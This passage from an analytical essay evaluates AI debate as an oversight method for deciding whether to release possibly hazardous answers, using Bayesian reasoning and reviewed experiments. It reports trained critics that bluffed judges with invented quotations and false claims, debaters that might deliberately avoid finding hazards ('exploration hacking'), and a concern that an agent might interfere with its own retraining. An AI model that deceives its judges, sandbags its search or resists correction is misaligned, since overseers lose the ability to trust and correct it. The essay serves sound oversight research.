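| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 22 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 51 | 3 | 47 | 1 |
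| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 27 | 5 | 33 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 53 | 4 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 37 | 16 | 43 | 11 |

The critics missed between about a fifth and a half of the wrong answers but seldom objected to correct ones. The puzzle figures are rough because they come from fewer than 50 wrong answers per pair. Compared with consultancy, debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts for the first three pairs in the table but made no clear difference for the last two. The critics in those two pairs were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they could do little to help the judge.

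A hazard debater that performed like these critics would miss many dangerous answers and raise few false alarms. That would be bad for a release decision, where a missed hazard does far more harm than a false alarm. But nobody had trained these critics to win, and they were free to agree with the answer, whereas a hazard debater has to argue that it is dangerous.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics, a critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the solution really had skipped. It also learned to complain about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. One version of the critic's instructions told it to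 confirm correct solutions, but training overrode that instruction.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic mostly bluffed against this judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and added bold type and capital letters. Its valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes. In early trials with the ordinary judge and no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

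Other critics were trained with access to the correct answers. Those that only had to say whether a solution was right learned reasonably well. Those that had to persuade the judge of the truth learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. Finding a real misuse route might therefore not be enough for a hazard debater, which would also have to convince the judge.

Two studies of critics outside debate measured both missed and invented flaws by planting flaws and checking which ones the critics caught and what else they reported. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's CriticGPT reviewed computer code. AI critics reported nitpicks and imaginary bugs much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ordinary ChatGPT. The models that reported more imaginary bugs also caught more of the real ones. Operators who push a hazard debater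 to miss fewer flaws should therefore expect more false alarms.

*CriticAL* (2024) suggests one way to ease this trade-off. Its AI critic looks for flaws in statistical models and must express each suspected flaw as a number calculated from the data. In one example, it proposed adding a missing variable for the floor of the building where each measurement was taken, while a simpler AI critic also proposed irrelevant variables such as soil type. The equivalent for the grid would be to require the hazard debater to run the grid model on every set it names. This would stop it from inventing a blackout in the model, but it could still invent facts about guards or tired crews.

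### When nobody answers an objection

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic's objection easily swayed the weakened judge when the solver could not reply. When the solver could reply, the judge focused on the mathematical details again, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With a reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The stronger judge gained nothing from a reply because it was already checking each step of the solution.

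Elasky and colleagues also found that replies made little difference with good judges. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether or not the debaters exchanged further speeches. These judges worked through the problem themselves and tested the critic's objection. In one programming case, the critic claimed that a program accepted impossible requests. The judge made up a small example, traced the program through it and confirmed the flaw.

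Other judges ignored valid objections. For the gpt-oss pair, Elasky and colleagues used an AI reviewer to label a sample of correct verdicts, and no human checked the labels. By those labels, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. It did so in its last speech, which the other side could not answer. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which did not exist, and accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

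An unanswered objection can therefore succeed or fail too easily, depending on the judge. The judge in a release debate is assumed to be unable to check the whole answer herself, so she may be closer to the weakened judges than to the good ones. This is a reason to let the safety debater reply to every proposed route and to give the judge a test she can run on any disputed route.

A safety debater can raise a different kind of objection by challenging the hazard debater to "name one working route", and the hazard debater may have no reply. Irving and colleagues built a website where people can play a game with a similar challenge. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. If one debater says that a certain pixel is green and the other doesn't use their pixel to disprove it, the judge can take the claim as true. In informal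 games, lying was extremely difficult. The judge can rely on a debater's silence in this game because both debaters see every pixel, whereas a hazard debater may be silent because it hasn't found a route that exists.

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues gives some idea of how far a critic's failure to find a flaw can be trusted. Their critics could agree with an answer if they found nothing wrong with it. Across the five pairs, 26 to 39 per cent of all answers were wrong, compared with 9 to 26 per cent of the answers that a critic agreed with. For the Opus pair, the error rate fell only from 39 per cent of all answers to 26 per cent of those the critic agreed with. A misuse route may be much harder to find than a bug, because a critic looking for a bug only has to test one program against one stated task.

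### Debates about harmful content

Some experiments do ask models to argue about harm. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* tested its critic, defender and judge on 11,100 responses that AI models gave to harmful requests, many of them disguised. Human annotators labeled each response with a score from 1 to 10 for how much it would help someone do harm. Two more people reviewed a response when the first annotator's score and the scores from two AI judges were far apart.

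The study measures agreement with these labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With a 14-billion-parameter model in every role, kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, and further rounds lowered it slightly. GPT-4o, a much larger model judging alone, reached 0.76. Debate helped the small model, but kappa does not distinguish missed harms from false alarms. Suppose that half of 1,000 responses are harmful. A judge that misses 50 of them and raises 10 false alarms gets the same kappa as one that misses 10 and raises 50, though operators deciding on a release would much prefer the second judge.

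*Aetheria* (2025), a debate system for checking content that combines text and images, does report the two errors separately. After one round of debate, 18.0 per cent of the items it flagged were false alarms, and after two rounds 17.2 per cent were. The paper credits this drop to a lenient debater that supplies context for items that look worse than they are. After three rounds the system missed 13.4 per cent of the harmful items, more than after two, so the extra debate apparently made the judge let more harmful content through. The paper suggests that too much scrutiny leads to over-refusal, but over-refusal would produce more false alarms, not more missed harms.

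In the jailbreak study, the annotators' decision counts as the correct verdict. That is reasonable for a response that openly explains how to commit a crime. It would not work for the grid answer, because the annotators would first have to settle the question under debate.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments sets a hazard claim against a safety claim about an answer the judge cannot assess. The studies of harmful content compare both claims, but they use responses that people can understand. The mathematics and programming studies use harder answers, but their critics look for mistakes rather than harmful uses.

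A small version of the missing experiment could use 100 model grids, each with 100 substations and a short document of operating advice. Researchers could make two versions of every grid. In the dangerous version, exactly one set of three substations blacks out the grid, and disconnecting a power line doesn't help. The safe version is the same except that disconnecting one particular line out of 200 stops the blackout. If each run took a millisecond, a computer could test all 161,700 sets of three on a grid in under three minutes, so the researchers would know the truth without asking an expert.

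The judges would have no engineering training. The researchers would first confirm that these judges could only guess from the document alone, much as the 2020 physics debates used judges who had got an easy question wrong. During a debate, the judge could run the model twice, once on a set the hazard debater named and once on a line the safety debater named.

Neither debater should be able to search everything. The hazard debater could test 16,170 sets and the safety debater 20 lines, each a tenth of the possibilities. Random search would then succeed one time in ten, and any higher rate would measure how well the debater knew where to look. The researchers could also have some copies of each debater search before reading the opponent's arguments and others search afterward. If the second group did worse, the arguments would be making the truth harder to find.

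The results should keep four numbers apart:

- how often the hazard debater found the fatal set
- how often the safety debater found the line that stops the blackout
- how many dangerous grids the judge called safe
- how many safe grids the judge called dangerous

With these numbers, the researchers could tell whether a hazard was missed because the search failed or because the judge saw the right set and didn't believe it. They could also tell whether false alarms happened mainly because the safety debater failed to find the line.

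A hundred dangerous grids would be enough to reveal a large problem, but not to show that the procedure is safe. Even if the judge caught all hundred, the true rate of missed hazards could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 dangerous grids without a miss. Even that result would apply only to hazards that a computer can list in advance.

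## What the judge may conclude when no misuse route has been shown

Suppose the debate over the grid answer ends and the judge has accepted no misuse route. The hazard debater may have named none, or the judge may have rejected every route it named. Either way, the debate has ended in silence. How much that silence is worth depends on three probabilities:

- π, the chance before the debate that the answer is hazardous
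- c, the chance that the hazard debater finds a working route and the judge accepts it, if one exists
- f, the chance that the judge accepts a false route, if no working one exists

### The chance of hazard after silence

A silent debate may have missed the route in a hazardous answer, which has probability π(1−c). Or the answer may be harmless and the judge may have accepted no false route, which has probability (1−π)(1−f). By Bayes' theorem, the chance of hazard after silence is the missed hazards as a share of all silent debates:

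π(1−c) / [π(1−c) + (1−π)(1−f)]

Suppose π is 1 per cent, c is 90 per cent and f is 5 per cent, and the operators hold 100,000 debates. Of the 1,000 hazardous answers, the debates expose 900 and miss 100. Of the 99,000 harmless answers, the judge accepts a false route for 4,950 and no route for 94,050. In total, the judge accepts no route in 94,150 debates, and about 0.1 per cent of those answers are hazardous. The judge accepts a route in the other 5,850, and only about 15 per cent of those answers are hazardous.

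The judge can reduce the number of false alarms by sending each accepted route to a second panel. If the panel rejects nine in ten of the false routes and keeps all the real ones, 495 false alarms remain beside 900 real ones, and 65 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. She can't run this check when no route has been shown, because the panel would have nothing to examine.

If the judge has accepted no misuse route, the odds of hazard are multiplied by (1−c)/(1−f), where c is the chance that the judge accepts a route when the answer is hazardous and f is the chance when it is safe. In this example, that divides the odds by 9.5. The lack of an accepted route is evidence of safety only because c is greater than f. If the hazard debater never found a real route and its bluffs worked equally well on every answer, the odds would not change.

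Whether 0.1 per cent is low enough depends on the stakes. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as the answer would do good, the operators should release the answer only when the chance that it is hazardous is below about one in a million. With π at 1 per cent and f at 5 per cent, the formula gives a chance that low only if c is above about 99.99 per cent.

| Chance of hazard before the debate | After silence, if c is 90 per cent | After an accepted route, if c is 90 per cent | c needed for one in a million after silence |
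|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 in 87 | 67 per cent | 99.999 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 940 | 15 per cent | 99.99 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 9,500 | 1.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 in 95,000 | 0.2 per cent | 99 per cent |

The first column is probably the hardest to fill in. Nobody has recorded how many earlier answers like the grid answer led to disaster, so two reasonable judges could start from priors that differ by a factor of 100.

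For c to be high, the hazard debater must usually find the route and the judge must usually accept it. If the debater finds 95 per cent of routes and the judge accepts 95 per cent of those, c is only about 90 per cent. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, even GPT-5.2 as judge reached an overall accuracy of only about 90 per cent after debate, far below 99.99 per cent.

### Why repeating the debate adds little

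If debates were independent, the operators could hold more of them. Each debate that showed no misuse route would divide the odds that the answer is hazardous by 9.5 again, and five in a row would bring a 1 per cent chance below one in a million. More debates would also cause more false alarms. With five chances to accept a false route, the judge would block 23 per cent of harmless answers.

Copies of the same model are not independent, because they tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose the model never finds 5 per cent of hazards and finds each of the others in about 95 per cent of debates. In a single debate, c is still 90 per cent. But after five silent debates the chance of hazard is about 0.07 per cent, only slightly below the 0.1 per cent after one. Almost all the remaining hazards are ones the model cannot find, so a sixth debate would not help.

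*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes this kind of repetition for an AI-written research paper. A "checker" version of the model debates the paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate catches mistakes the checker makes occasionally, but not those it makes every time.

Researchers have measured how often AI judges make the same errors, which may give a rough idea of how many errors would be shared by debaters arguing that an answer is hazardous. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two responses. The main group was five small open models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much statistical information as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ at 0.21, the ten judges were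 worth about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second seed was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge. Hossain and colleagues warn that these figures measure lost information and do not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

Using a judge model from a different company may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. These three made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but in Hossain and colleagues' newer study, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)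 found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Even a different type of system may make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judging model's confident errors.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of strong and weak models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the independent information from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three best models, at 91.5 per cent against 93.3. But a release debate doesn't need a majority, because one working route is enough to show hazard. A weaker hazard debater that searches in unusual places could therefore be worth adding even if it loses most of its debates.

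### When a flaw should have come to light

According to Barnes and Christiano, an obfuscated argument is a problem only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that its opponent would be expected to show any flaw that existed. In a release debate, the judge can therefore treat silence as evidence of safety only if she has reason to believe that c, the probability that a debater would show a misuse route if one existed, is high.

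Barnes and Christiano list three ways the honest debater can fail to provide this reason. The claim that the opponent would have found any flaw may be false. It may be true without the honest debater knowing it. Or the honest debater may know it from experience but be unable to explain it to the judge. For example, a safety debater that has seen thousands of grid models might be right that any fatal set in this one would be obvious. But the judge hasn't seen those models and can't tell whether the debater knows this or is bluffing.

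The value of c depends on the search. If the search tests all 161,700 sets on the small grid, c is close to 1. Reading two hundred pages of control theory for any possible misuse is like looking for the factors of RSA-2048. In that case c is practically zero, and the judge learns almost nothing from a failed search.

The debaters could argue about c. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument is the kind whose flaw is hard to find. The team replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the honest debater might have only an intuition, which is hard to defend. In a release debate, the judge could ask for a test of the hazard debater instead of an argument.

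### Measuring the hazard debater's search

The operators could plant hazards by having experts alter answers believed to be harmless so that each one opens a misuse route. They would then count how often the hazard debater finds the route and the judge accepts it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that c is above 99.99 per cent, they would need about 30,000 planted hazards with no misses, or about 47,000 with one miss. Producing that many is easy for model grids that a computer can generate, but probably impossible if experts must write each one by hand.

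Even a perfect score would apply only to hazards like the planted ones. The experts can't plant routes that nobody has thought of, which are the ones the judge most needs help with. An altered passage might also stand out from the text around it, so that the debater learns to spot the editing instead of the hazard.

To measure false alarms (f), the operators need answers they know to be harmless. An expert can make an answer hazardous on purpose, but knowing that an answer is harmless takes a proof of safety. The operators could use answers with short proofs, such as those about the small grid, but the judge may be better at rejecting false routes in simple cases.

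Two hazard debaters could help estimate how many hazardous answers both have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two debaters search the same real answers, and experts confirm the routes they find. The first finds hazards in 60 answers and the second in 50, with 30 answers in common. Since the second found half of the first one's hazards, it probably finds about half of all hazards. That suggests 100 hazardous answers, of which the two together found 80 and missed 20. The method needs no planted hazards, but it assumes the debaters search independently. If both tend to miss the same hazards, their findings overlap too much and the estimate of missed hazards comes out too low.

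A debater might also deliberately avoid finding hazards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* discusses "exploration hacking", in which a model in training avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. A hazard debater could do this by not looking for certain kinds of route. In one of the tests the paper suggests, developers continue training one debater while the other stays fixed, and watch whether the fixed one's reward falls. For a release decision, the operators could continue training the hazard debater and see whether it starts finding routes in answers it had passed. The paper also suggests taking many samples from a trusted model and using the best of them to estimate how much more a longer search should find. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee this way.

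In the comments under UK AISI's post about the paper, a critic doubts that such tests can show when a search has gone far enough. The critic expects debaters to keep improving with more training, so their performance would never level off at a point where the developers could stop. The critic also describes a secret that, like a password, a judge could check at once but a model would never find by trial and error. A fatal set of ten unremarkable substations is such a secret. If the hazard debater knew the set and withheld it, further training might never reveal it.

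Tests of the judge can mislead too. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that the questions people normally answer are very different from those trained debaters would ask them. A judge who is right about 99 per cent of ordinary engineering questions could be wrong about most of the questions in a debate if the debaters learn to choose the kinds she gets wrong.

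### Release, withhold or "not known"

When c is uncertain, the outcome depends largely on what the operators do by default. One rule is to release an answer unless the hazard debater shows a working route. Its defenders can point out that hazard is easier to prove than safety, since one route is enough to prove hazard, while many harmless answers have no short proof of safety. Judge Warren and the American biosecurity board both began with a presumption in favour of publication.

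Supporters of release can also argue that withholding an answer may harm people. The engineers asked for the grid answer to prevent blackouts. Suppose that withholding it carries a 1 in 500 chance of a blackout as bad as the one a saboteur might cause. The operators should then release the answer if its chance of enabling the catastrophe is below 0.2 per cent. A debate that shows no misuse route would lower that chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so a c of 90 per cent is enough to change the decision.

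The opposite rule is to withhold an answer unless the safety debater proves that it is safe. Its defenders can argue that operators can release a withheld answer later but can never take back a published one, and that whoever creates a risk should have to justify it. Developers of dangerous technology already do something similar when they write a safety case, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In 2025 the paper reported that several AI companies had committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

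A third option is to let the judge answer "not known". Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debating a question that is too hard would produce a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so they would reward a debater for defending ignorance. Their example is a long board game. Alice says that nobody can settle who would win within 100 moves. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable, and if he doesn't, Alice was right to claim ignorance.

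In a release debate, one debater could claim that no argument will settle the question within 100 checks by the judge, and the other would try to find one that does. But the outcome again depends on how well the second debater searches. If it fails, the judge still doesn't know whether a stronger debater would have found a misuse route, or a proof of safety, within the limit.

Suppose the safety debater can prove safety for a tenth of the harmless answers, and the judge wrongly accepts a proof of safety for one hazardous answer in 10,000. Under the third rule, the judge says "hazardous" if she accepts a misuse route, "safe" if she accepts a proof of safety but no misuse route, and "not known" otherwise. The operators release only the "safe" answers. The 100,000 answers from before would then divide as follows.

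| Rule | Harmless answers released | Harmless answers withheld | Hazardous answers released, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless hazard is shown | 94,050 | 4,950 | 100 |
| Withhold unless safety is shown | 9,900 | 89,100 | 0.1 |
| Three verdicts | 9,405 | 4,950 as "hazardous", 84,645 as "not known" | 0.01 |

If each harmless release gains one unit and each hazardous release loses a million, releasing by default gains 94,050 units and loses 100 million. That rule is worthwhile only if a hazardous release does less than about 940 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Withholding by default gains 9,900 and loses 100,000. The three-verdict rule gains 9,405 and loses 10,000, so it almost breaks even. At these stakes, the operators would do best to release nothing until the judge makes fewer mistakes about proofs. If she wrongly accepted a proof for only one hazardous answer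 in 20,000, the three-verdict rule would gain more than it loses.

These figures are optimistic because they treat a missed route and a wrongly accepted proof as independent mistakes. A hazard debater that overlooks a route through the south of the grid would probably also overlook the flaw in a proof that the south is secure.

With the third verdict, the operators lose most of the oracle's usefulness, because about 85 per cent of its answers end up as "not known". For each of these, they could run a longer search, ask the oracle for a shorter answer that is easier to vet, or show the answer only to people they have checked. But if they always withhold such answers, the hazard debater gets the outcome it argues for without showing a misuse route, so it has less reason to look for one.

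Irving and colleagues recognise that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can ever be certain of anything. They say the operators could only partly measure whether debaters admit ignorance too often or too rarely. The operators would notice if a debater pleaded ignorance so often that the debates became useless, but they might not notice if a debater failed to admit ignorance when it should have and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

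The judge's confidence is not a reliable guide to when she should say "not known". In one test in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave at least 90 per cent probability to 1,296 of its verdicts. Only 42 of those were wrong, but they made up 38 per cent of all its errors. Sending only the less confident verdicts to a human for review would have missed those 42 errors.

UK AISI describes a stricter test, in which the opponent may overwrite the judge's answers to a small share ε of questions and an argument wins only if it still holds afterward. On the small grid, the hazard debater could defeat "none of the 161,700 sets works" by overwriting a single answer. The safety debater could likewise defeat any route by overwriting the answer about one of its six steps. If the operators recorded "not known" whenever neither argument survived, they would probably record it almost every time. In the comments,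 a reader asks how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no known answers. The person who replied suggests either spending more on some questions to get more accurate answers, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but concedes that the second method "isn't amazing". For a release decision, that method would set the margin of safety by how much usefulness the operators can give up, not by how often the judge is wrong.

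Irving defends a similar limit in the discussion of UK AISI's safety case. He compares people's present understanding to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in extreme conditions but reliable within limits that physicists could identify before they had a better theory. People could restrict AI systems to questions within the known limits, even if the systems know the better theory. He calls this a "capability cap" and says it works only if people don't have to answer questions beyond it. For example, an oracle's operators might refuse to release any answer beyond the cap, but a competitor with lower standards might then publish something similar.

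### A safety case that tolerates some errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* imagines an AI agent doing AI research for a company in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours, returns a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives mostly correct answers.
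3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the fourth claim, the developer estimates Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research, and argues that the agent can't take that many. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad. It will take ten bad actions on average. If Z is 50, the chance of reaching it is negligible, but if Z is 1, the agent is almost certain to succeed.

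Operators make a release decision only once, and if they are wrong, they may have published the route to a catastrophe. The chance of disaster is then the chance that the verdict is wrong. An error rate of 1 per cent, which was harmless when sabotage took 50 bad actions, is 10,000 times too high for the million-to-one stakes.

The third claim also fails. It relies on what Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a low-stakes setting, where no small group of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. There, developers can let a system make mistakes, collect the data and retrain it before the damage adds up. Christiano defines the condition using ρ, the most damage a single decision can do, and k, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. Their product has to be small compared with everything at stake. When a single published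 answer could cause a catastrophe, ρ is already too large, however quickly the developers retrain. The answer stays public even if they teach the debaters not to miss that kind of route again.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that both claims fail in high-stakes settings. In the comments, one of its authors agrees that the fourth claim is the weakest even in the intended setting, partly because the agent might persuade people to abandon the precautions or interfere with its own retraining. The first two claims also need much more evidence. Elasky and colleagues tested only a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers.

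Another commenter doubts that debate suits decisions of this kind at all. Many important questions for an advanced AI would have the form "should we do X?", where X might be releasing a commercial technology. The commenter argues that answering them requires predicting how the whole world will respond, and finds it very hard to see how a debate could come close to proving such a prediction, even if nobody is trying to deceive.

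The paper gives two reasons for hope in high-stakes settings. First, the system could generate many candidate actions and filter them before carrying any out. For example, the oracle could produce twenty versions of its advice on the grid, and the debaters could look for one that is easy to defend. This is expected to help with the third claim but not to fully repair the fourth. Second, the evidence for the first two claims may extend further, for instance because human judges may make fewer mistakes when a mistake would be more serious. That is plausible for dangers that people can see, since a judge would presumably look harder at a step that could black out a continent. It helps less with a route that nobody has named, because higher stakes don't make the fatal set of substations easier to find.
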